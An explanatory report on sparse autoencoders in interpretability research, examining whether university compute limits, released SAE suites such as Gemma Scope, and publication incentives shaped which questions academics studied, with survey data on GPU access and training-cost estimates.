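# How compute limits and publication rewards shaped university research on sparse autoencoders

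## Sparse autoencoders and the people who study them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of parts that a person can try to read. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 drew wide attention to the method. By January 2025, SAEs and their close relatives were the most popular way to break a model's activity into parts without labelled examples, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

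Companies, universities, non-profits and individuals have all worked on SAEs. The university researchers generally had less computing power than the companies, could look inside only open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and needed to publish conference papers. Most of the evidence on whether these conditions explain what they chose to study is indirect.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

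A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open-weight models whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries, respectively.

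Few neurons in a language model stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), studied this in very small networks, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so five features must overlap and will interfere when they occur together. If each feature is rare, this interference is rare too, and the network performs better by storing all five.

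Bricken and colleagues trained models to avoid superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain why using an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty when A is present, but otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because training minimizes loss, it favors the neuron that mixes two features.

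An SAE leaves the model as it is and works on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of strengths c, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc + b′

The SAE learns the matrices W and D and the vectors b and b′. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of c is the strength of one latent, and each latent has a direction in activation space, which is a column of D. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over many activations:

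L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by α, a number the researcher picks. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything in it. If α is too large, the SAE discards information.

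Take an activation with three entries, x = (1.3, 1.6, 0.8), and an SAE with five latents, with b′ set to zero. Suppose the encoder computes the scores 2, −0.7, 1, −0.2 and −1.5. After the ReLU only latent 1, at strength 2, and latent 3, at strength 1, are active. If latent 1 points along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent 3 along (0, 0, 1), the decoder returns

2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0).

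The SAE's output is off by (0.1, 0, −0.2), a squared error of 0.05. With α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03, so the loss is 0.08. Switching latent 3 off would leave a single active latent and reduce the penalty by α, but it would raise the squared error by 0.6, to 0.65. It would therefore lower the loss only if α were above 0.6.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, though their largest had 131,072.

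### Latents, features and the ways to test them

Early papers often used "feature" to mean both a property that researchers think the model represents and an entry in the SAE's dictionary. Strictly, only the property is a feature. The dictionary entry is a latent, which may or may not capture a feature. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on words beginning with "e", except "elephant", because a separate latent fires on that word instead. Someone who looked only at the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the fact that "elephant" begins with "e".

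Researchers rely on proxy metrics, scores taken as signs of a good SAE, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Two common ones from the loss are the reconstruction error and L0, the average number of latents active on a token (the toy activation above has two). Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work, as test loss does in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

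Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability with an automated score. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, then uses that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. By this measure, their latents were far easier to interpret than neurons in the early layers, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

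Reconstruction error also matters in practice. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The SAE evidently failed to capture information that GPT-4 uses to predict text.

Researchers usually compare SAEs with a simpler tool, the linear probe. A linear probe is a classifier, often logistic regression, trained on activations with labelled examples. To test whether a model's activations encode whether a headline made the front page, a researcher collects headlines that did and headlines that didn't, records the activations, and fits a weight to each entry in the activation vector. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) included a dataset of such headlines among the 113 they assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*,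 which compares probes on SAE latents with probes on ordinary activations. A large part of an SAE's appeal is that, unlike a probe, it doesn't require the researcher to name the concept in advance.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. With an SAE, researchers add the direction of a latent. Raising latent 3 in the toy example from strength 1 to strength 4 adds 3 × (0, 0, 1) and turns the activation into (1.3, 1.6, 3.8). This edit leaves the reconstruction error in place. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction would also delete the error, so the experimenter could not tell which change had the effect. Researchers can also steer without an SAE, and the usual baseline is a direction computed from labelled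 examples.

### Who does the research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models), have published SAE research. They can read the activations of their own closed models. Researchers elsewhere depend on open-weight models and often on released suites, which are sets of trained SAEs that someone else has published. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up latents and steering models with them, lists SAEs from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Fudan University, the Chinese company Alibaba, and individuals such as David Chanin and Joseph Bloom.

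Non-profits supply much of what the others use. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models and has released its own SAEs. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia and works on SAELens, a code library for training and analysing SAEs. Goodfire, a start-up, employs founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as professors on leave.

Among the mentoring programmes, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) matters most here. It pairs newcomers with established researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some continue for six to twelve months in London. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and 48% of the scholars were studying for a degree. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is one of the mentors. In his call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, he offers about eight places in the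 12-week phase and notes that five of the eight scholars in a recent cohort had started with minimal experience in the field.

One person can be a university researcher, a programme fellow and a lab employee's mentee all at once. Joshua Engels gives an MIT address on his paper with Kantamneni. MATS lists him as its fellow on that paper, and Nanda, the paper's last author, names him among his past scholars. People also move between organisations. Hoagy Cunningham gave EleutherAI and MATS as his affiliations in 2023 and co-wrote Anthropic's main SAE paper the following year, and Kantamneni's name is now on an Anthropic release.

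Many of these links involve one person, Nanda. The Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* page, part of a survey of AI safety work in 2025, lists 44 outputs on SAEs and related methods, and he is an author of at least 12. The compilers chose which outputs to include, so the fraction is only a rough guide to his share of the research, but few academic fields have a company team leader who contributes to so much of the work. He has also helped to fund the shared tools. On the grants site Manifund, he wrote that he had suggested Decode apply for computing money and that he expected to fund at least part of it.

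A paper can count as university work if the research was led from a university, whatever other affiliations the researchers hold. The MIT paper counts under this rule. But the rule doesn't establish who chose the question or whose computers ran the experiments. A mentor from a lab may have shaped a paper that counts as academic, and a programme may have supplied resources that a survey of university computing would miss. Both possibilities make differences between university and lab output harder to interpret.

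### Chronology

- September 2022: Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*.
- September 2023: Cunningham and colleagues publish on SAEs for the Pythia models.
- October 2023: Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity*.
- March 2024: Neuronpedia opens its programming interface to researchers.
- May 2024: Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Claude 3 Sonnet.
- June 2024: OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, on GPT-4.
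- August 2024: Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope, a suite for its Gemma 2 models.
- October 2024: Fudan University's Llama Scope.
- December 2024: BatchTopK, a new SAE design.
- February 2025: Kantamneni and colleagues compare SAEs with linear probes.
- March 2025: the benchmark SAEBench; Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives SAEs lower priority.
- September 2025: *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025).
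- February 2026: *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data.
- May 2026: Alibaba's Qwen Scope.
- October 2026: Lamsiyah and colleagues survey 138 SAE studies.

### Three claims and their rivals

The first claim is that limited compute narrowed the questions university researchers asked. If it is right, university papers should concentrate on small models and experiments that need little compute, and industry labs, which have more compute, should have asked different questions.

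The second claim is that released suites led researchers to study the models and layers those suites covered. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 and Llama Scope on Llama 3.1. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a group can use a released suite to study a question it already had.

The third claim is that publication rewards favoured new methods and refutations over slower work such as replication. The part about refutations is harder to support, because in February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies that had found SAEs unhelpful on a practical task, and they called the shortage surprising. If reviewers did welcome negative results, researchers were slow to produce them.

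Fashion, among other things, could have produced much the same record. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher who blogs as agarriga attributes much of the excitement of 2023 and 2024 to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he mentored, and sees the turning point in Google DeepMind's announcement that it was stopping work on SAEs. This is one participant's recollection, and papers on SAEs continued to appear. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues include, 18 date from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 up to mid-October. They warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve, and because they date a preprint by its later conference version, part of the 2026 figure reflects earlier enthusiasm.

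Money from safety funders could also have drawn students to SAEs, whatever their universities' computing budgets. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly", naming the frontier labs, the Long Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and puts the workforce at 50 to 100 full-time equivalents. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic and Open Philanthropy as supporters. But SAEs were not the only well-supported choice, since the same review estimates 100 to 200 full-time equivalents for reverse engineering.

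Training programmes might account for the pattern too. A newcomer with 12 weeks needs a small question that can be studied with existing tools and can lead to a paper. Among the scholars in one MATS extension, 75% published something, and 57% of those had work accepted at a conference. MATS fellows produced both a new design, the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, and a new evaluation, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. Tight deadlines and tight computing budgets would affect a project in similar ways, and readers can rarely tell from the finished paper which of them shaped it.

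The last rival explanation is the simplest. Researchers studied SAEs because they looked like a good idea, and they partly were. Individual neurons are hard to interpret, and SAEs addressed that problem and could find concepts that nobody had thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues still recommend them where a reusable vocabulary of latents helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions, but advise anyone with a known target to begin with a supervised probe. If the method's promise drew people in, universities would have studied SAEs even with ten times the compute, though perhaps on larger models.

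## Surveys and measurements of university computing power

Researchers train and run language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The experiments a university group can run depend on the number, speed and memory of its GPUs and on how long its members can use them. The surveys below cover AI researchers in general, so they describe the conditions around university SAE research but not the resources of any particular SAE group.

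### The Brown University survey

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey in which a Brown University team asked other academics what hardware they could use for a single project. The 50 respondents came from 35 institutions, and about 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The team treated 1 to 8 GPUs as the normal academic range.

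Few respondents could rent more computing power, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Price is part of the reason. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Some 41% of respondents also said their cluster could not spread one job over several machines. A single machine usually holds at most eight GPUs, so these respondents could rarely use more than eight for one job. One respondent reported queues of two to three days, and another said queues grew much longer before deadlines.

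GPU memory determines which models a researcher can load. Respondents most often mentioned the RTX 3090 (24 GB, about $1,300), the A6000 (48 GB, $4,800) and the A100 (80 GB, $19,000). Models are commonly stored at two bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB and fits on one RTX 3090. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB and needs at least two A100s. Most respondents could therefore read activations from a mid-sized open-weight model.

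Training a language model from scratch is much harder. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for several models, including the Pythia family that Cunningham and colleagues used for their SAEs, and used those times to estimate how long a full run would take. The table gives their estimates in days, using the most efficient settings they found.

| Model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
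|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia-410M | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

Only 10% of respondents had any access to H100s, the newest type of GPU at the time. Training Pythia-1B on four A100s would have taken 41 days with default settings, instead of 18. These training times largely explain why university groups study models that others have trained. They don't explain what the groups do with those models, because training an SAE usually takes far less compute.

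The sample is small and self-selected. The team recruited for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the 41% figure and 10 points on the 85% figure. This recruitment could bias the results in either direction, because people who are short of GPUs have more reason to fill in a survey about GPUs, but people at teaching colleges are less likely to hear about one. Model analysis is the category closest to interpretability, and 57% of respondents used GPUs for it, but Khandelwal and colleagues don't report that group's hardware separately.

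An older and larger survey had similar results. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues questioned 312 people who work on natural language processing (NLP) in universities and companies for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of the 229 who reported how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still cited the Brown figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) to describe the academic side of the gap with industry.

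### Hardware reported in papers

Published papers provide a larger and more recent sample. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. When a paper gave both the type and number of GPUs, they calculated computing power by multiplying the number by the chip's theoretical top speed. They kept only the largest set-up in each paper.

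By this measure, the median paper's computing power rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure equals the peak speed of four A100s, so the typical NLP paper that year reported about as much hardware as the typical Brown respondent had a year earlier. Very large set-ups remained uncommon in 2025, when 11.7% of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The share of these papers using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025.

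Papers with an industry affiliation reported about 85% more capacity than others, after adjustment for year, conference and topic. Chen and colleagues found the most hardware in work on language-model agents, code models and language modelling, and the least in older areas such as syntax and sentiment analysis. They do not name interpretability in either group.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide somewhat closer evidence in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Foundation models are large models, mainly language models, that others adapt to many uses. The team collected papers about them from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 (the paper gives the total as both 5,889 and 6,517) and surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, because a few projects used far more than the rest. Work on pre-training,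 the initial training of a model on general data, used significantly more GPUs than other work. GPU use did not differ significantly between subject areas, which included explainable AI.

Even if interpretability researchers had been unusually short of hardware, this comparison could easily have failed to show it. Explainable AI was a small group in the sample, as NLP and computer vision made up 92% of the papers and all other areas combined made up 8%. The category also covers much more than SAEs.

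Papers also do not reliably report the GPUs their authors used. Hao and colleagues compared the published GPU count with the author's answer for 140 papers. In 65 of them the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 21 fewer. Some respondents said they had run experiments that were left out of the final version. Only 38.5% of the papers Chen and colleagues studied gave both a GPU type and a number. Their measure also ignores time, so four GPUs used for an afternoon count the same as four used for three months.

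### How fast the gap is growing

In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the annual growth of large computing installations at about 18% for American universities, 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's capacity to universities' grows by about half every year, and would have more than tripled in the three years from autumn 2023, when SAEs became popular.

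These rates apply to installations with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 trillion operations per second, and they may not match what individual researchers experienced. The median in Chen and colleagues' papers rose almost fourteenfold in five years, or about 69% a year. Part of the difference must come from the papers with industry authors. Another part may come from the campus machines, because many also serve physics, climate science and other fields, so their total capacity is a poor measure of how much computing power AI researchers gained.

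For interpretability research, the size of the newest models matters as much as the number of GPUs on campus. Allen and Taufer cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable AI models has doubled about every five months, and that industry produced nearly 90% of such models in 2024. A university group whose hardware improved by 69% a year would still have fallen further behind the models it might want to study. Most of the leading models were also closed, and more GPUs would not have given the group access to them.

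### Differences among universities

Computing power varies widely within academia. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, announced in March 2026 that it was expanding its cluster to 1,144 GPUs. According to John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, a single large project will be able to use almost 400 H200s, a successor to the H100, while smaller projects use the rest. At the other extreme, a professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. Kempner has 286 times as many GPUs, and most of them are much faster.

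This comparison needs some care because a whole research community shares the Kempner cluster and the announcement is publicity for the cluster. The expansion also came too late to affect the SAE papers of 2023 to 2025, although the institute already had 528 GPUs before it. Still, an average over universities can hide large differences. The Brown survey's respondents included someone in Oman who found it difficult to get GPUs in the Middle East and someone in Switzerland, where universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

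Lee and colleagues had found the same kind of inequality in 2021. In both industry and academia, most respondents had few GPUs and a small number had many. Fifteen respondents, each with more than 100, had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. People at large companies tended to have more than academics, but the pairwise differences between job groups were not statistically significant.

In the United States, shared national computers have mostly served universities that were already strong in research, although they could in principle narrow the gap in computing power between universities. Allen and Taufer report that the country's top category of research universities accounted for about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. A newer programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its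 first two and a half years.

Comparing universities with different amounts of compute tests the compute explanation better than the usual comparison with industry, because frontier labs also differ from universities in staff, secrecy, commercial aims and access to closed models. If limited compute narrowed the questions that academics asked about SAEs, groups with hundreds of GPUs should have asked broader questions than groups with four. The surveys don't match hardware to SAE papers, so they can't show whether this happened.

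### Compute or talent

Researchers may be short of GPUs, but other constraints may limit their work more. The main evidence for this comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, with 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

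Ninety percent of the researchers rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. This question probably favours talent, since few people would call their own skill unimportant to their best work. A question about how they would spend a doubled project budget avoids this problem. 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth chose compute. Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

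Academics spent less money on compute than people in industry, but the GPU-hours that the two groups reported for their most compute-intensive project did not differ significantly. GPU-hours are a crude measure because an hour on an RTX 3090 counts the same as an hour on an A100, which is more than four times as fast. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper cards. Academics were also more likely to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

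Other features of the survey also limit how directly its results apply to SAEs. Gelles and colleagues listed about 31,000 researchers, and fewer than 2% of them responded. Many respondents worked in computer vision, robotics or reinforcement learning. The survey ran in the spring and summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and more than a year before the papers that made SAEs popular. Respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried about future compute, and the academics among them worried most. As language models grew, more researchers may have come to resemble these heavy users.

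Grants were the most popular form of government support, with 325 votes, but compute came second with 268, ahead of data with 238 and technical staff with 148. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers like compute because they can use it for anything. Researchers may also be short of both people and compute. Economists call a constraint binding if relaxing it would change the outcome, and a group can face two binding constraints at once. A new engineer needs machines to run experiments on, and a professor with one student can make little use of 400 GPUs.

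The surveys are compatible, and together they suggest that scarce compute changed how people carried out their projects more often than it stopped them from starting. In the CSET survey, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 57% had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects in the past year. For SAEs, that would mean studying the same question on a smaller model, with fewer layers and fewer repeated runs. This effect is weaker than the claimed narrowing of the research questions themselves.

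### What the numbers can show about choice of topic

The survey answers may understate how much compute limits affect the choice of topics, because people choose projects that fit the compute they have. One CSET respondent would have liked more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. This person might never reject or revise a project for lack of compute, and would then look unconstrained in the data even though compute had influenced every choice. Similarly, a student who never considers training SAEs on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has no such project to abandon. Gelles and colleagues also raise the reverse possibility, that people who like compute-intensive work choose it, use a lot of compute and therefore worry about running out.

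The link between topic and hardware in published papers is ambiguous in the same way. Papers on agents may report more GPUs than papers on syntax because research on agents requires them, or because people who have GPUs choose to study agents. Funders could also produce the pattern by paying for both the topic and the machines. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on grants, academics may reasonably study what is fundable rather than what they consider most important, though they present this as a concern for the field to investigate.

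Chen and colleagues' main result is that a paper's hardware was only weakly related to its citations. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of reported capacity each year but only 27% to 32% of citations. Ten times the capacity was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. Most highly cited papers were outside the top 20% for hardware, so research on modest hardware can be widely cited.

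Chen and colleagues rank papers against others on the same topic, which removes any advantage of working on a more popular one. We can therefore learn little from this ranking about why people choose their topics. If a lack of GPUs kept a group out of a fashionable area, its papers would count as average or better in a quieter area. The data also don't include projects that nobody attempted.

A change in computing access unrelated to a group's interests would provide better evidence. The Kempner expansion might be useful if someone compared what its researchers studied before and after with what similar researchers studied elsewhere. Comparing applicants who narrowly won time on a national machine with those who narrowly missed it would be cleaner. It would be hard to find enough SAE papers for either study. A simpler check is to estimate the price of a neglected SAE experiment. If it would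 have taken four A100s less than a week, a shortage of compute is a poor explanation for why the typical university group didn't run it.

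## What it costs to train sparse autoencoders, and what released ones changed

Whether compute limited a university group depended on which SAE experiment it wanted to run. A group with one A100 could train an SAE on one layer of a small language model in an afternoon. Training Google DeepMind's whole Gemma Scope suite would have taken four A100s about four years.

### The cost of one autoencoder

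To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, store the activations or pass them straight to the SAE, and fit the SAE's dictionary to them. They often repeat the fitting many times, because each layer, dictionary width and sparsity level usually needs its own SAE.

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations as the run itself.

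Take an SAE with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, trained on 300 million tokens. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and the run can stop halfway through, so collecting the activations takes about

2 × 1.3 billion × 300 million = 7.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Each activation has 2,304 entries. The encoder and the decoder both need one weight for every pairing of an entry with a latent, which gives the SAE 2 × 2,304 × 16,384, or about 75.5 million, parameters. Training it takes about

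6 × 75.5 million × 300 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that, it collects the activations in an hour and three quarters and trains the SAE in 18 minutes. Badly optimised code might achieve only 10%, in which case the two steps would take about eight hours in total. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure than 40%, 50.8%, for one of its SAEs, using Google's own chips and carefully tuned code.

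In this example, running the language model accounts for 85% of the work, so training more SAEs on the same layer takes little extra compute. To check whether ten SAEs with different random starting values learn the same latents, a group could collect the activations once and train all ten in under five hours. If few papers on small models include such a check, a shortage of GPUs is not a good explanation.

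At two bytes per number, the activations take up 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one disk, but the disk would have to deliver about 1.3 gigabytes per second to keep the GPU busy, and an ordinary hard drive is several times slower. EleutherAI's training library, Sparsify, instead trains on activations as the model produces them and then discards them. This avoids storing the activations, but the researcher has to run the model again for each new round of training.

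University researchers can train an SAE even on a much larger model if one layer is enough. Llama 3.3 70B fits on four A100s. At the same 40%, those four GPUs would take about 16 hours to collect 300 million activations from a layer five eighths of the way through the model and train an SAE with 65,536 latents on them. The typical respondent to the Brown survey could use four GPUs for days.

These examples assume light training. Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16,384-latent SAEs on 4 billion tokens. With that many tokens, the Gemma example would take 27 hours instead of two. A group would also spend time on failed runs and on finding good settings.

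### From one layer to a whole suite

The compute needed grows quickly when researchers want SAEs throughout a model. The table extends the Gemma 2 2B example, still at 40% of an A100's top speed. It assumes that the group runs the model once and trains every SAE on the same activations.

| Job | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|
| One layer, 300 million tokens | 2 hours |
| All 26 layers | 11 hours |
| All 26 layers at five sparsity levels | 43 hours |
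| The same, with 4 billion tokens | 24 days |
| All of Gemma Scope | 16 years |

The fourth job would take six days on four A100s, but its activations would fill almost 500 terabytes. A group without that much disk space would have to run the model repeatedly, which would add to the time.

The last row is based on Lieberum and colleagues' report that the whole project used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that would take 16 years on one A100 or four years on four A100s. At about $1.85 per GPU-hour, the Amazon price in Khandelwal and colleagues' comparison, this would cost about $260,000, compared with $4 for the single SAE.

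Gemma Scope took so much compute because of the number of SAEs, their width and the amount of training data. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, and Lieberum and colleagues trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The compute needed also rises in proportion to an SAE's width. They report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,072 latents. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes eight of Google's TPUv3 chips about a day.

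They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Only an organisation that has the disks and can read them fast enough can save money this way. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second, and the team built shared servers that let several training jobs use the same stream of data.

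Labelling the latents adds to the cost. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025) note in *Group-SAE* that even automated descriptions can cost thousands of dollars. They tested descriptions for only 64 latents per SAE.

Lieberum and colleagues said they released their SAEs because the cost of training a comprehensive suite was limiting research outside industry. The arithmetic supports this claim for projects that need SAEs across a whole model, such as circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. It gives much less support to the idea that universities could not train SAEs at all.

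### The released suites

The table lists the main releases of SAEs for open-weight models.

| Release | Maker | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer |
| EleutherAI's SAEs, from 2024 | EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B, some Pythia models and others | Varies by model |
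| Goodfire's SAEs, January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer of each |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Every layer |
| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer |

Gemma Scope has SAEs at three places in each layer of the two smaller models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (a block of neurons), and the residual stream (the running total to which both add their results). Its stated aim was to make more ambitious safety and interpretability research easier for outsiders.

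Llama Scope offers dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, released so that other researchers would not have to train the same SAEs again. It is the only release in the table from a university, and it shows that at least one academic group could train a full suite on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Goodfire also had a commercial interest. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presents the release as a way to speed up interpretability research, but the same SAEs powered Ember, the company's paid product. Goodfire trained them on layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model, and assessed them partly by how well they could steer a model into behaviour such as talking like a pirate. EleutherAI's SAEs, by contrast, accompany its open interpretability research and its Sparsify library.

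Google DeepMind's second suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, was even larger. The public announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. The company hoped that researchers would use the suite to debug models, audit AI agents and study problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for both the base and chat versions of every model. The release also includes transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input and so help to trace computations through the model.

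The large release of 2026, *Qwen-Scope* by Alibaba's Qwen team, instead presents SAEs as tools for building models. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. The suite has 544 SAEs, with two sets for each of seven models, and covers only the residual stream. Two of the models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters.

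Outsiders could not exactly reproduce some of these suites, even with enough GPUs, because they lacked the same training data. The Qwen team trained on the company's own pre-training data, and Gemma Scope used text from the same distribution as the pre-training data for Google's first Gemma models.

### Shared access

Researchers can avoid much of the labelling by using Neuronpedia, which hosts demonstrations of both Gemma Scope suites and supplies descriptions of latents through its API. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), by an independent researcher, used ready-made SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and retrieved the descriptions automatically. The project required some fine-tuning of a small model but no SAE training and no labelling from scratch.

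The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) reduces the hardware a research group needs to run the language model itself. The project, led from Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open-weight models on shared GPUs. Researchers send it code that reads or changes activations and get the results back, so a group can experiment on a model too large for its own machines. The group still needs an SAE for that model, and for the largest models it may have to train one.

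### Cheaper training

Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of SAEs a model needs. Ghilardi and colleagues, from the University of Milan-Bicocca and the London School of Economics, used the fact that neighbouring layers have similar activations. Their method, Group-SAE, measures the angle between the activations of different layers, groups the most similar layers, and trains one SAE per group. They chose the smallest number of groups that kept the largest angle within each group, averaged across groups, below a set threshold.

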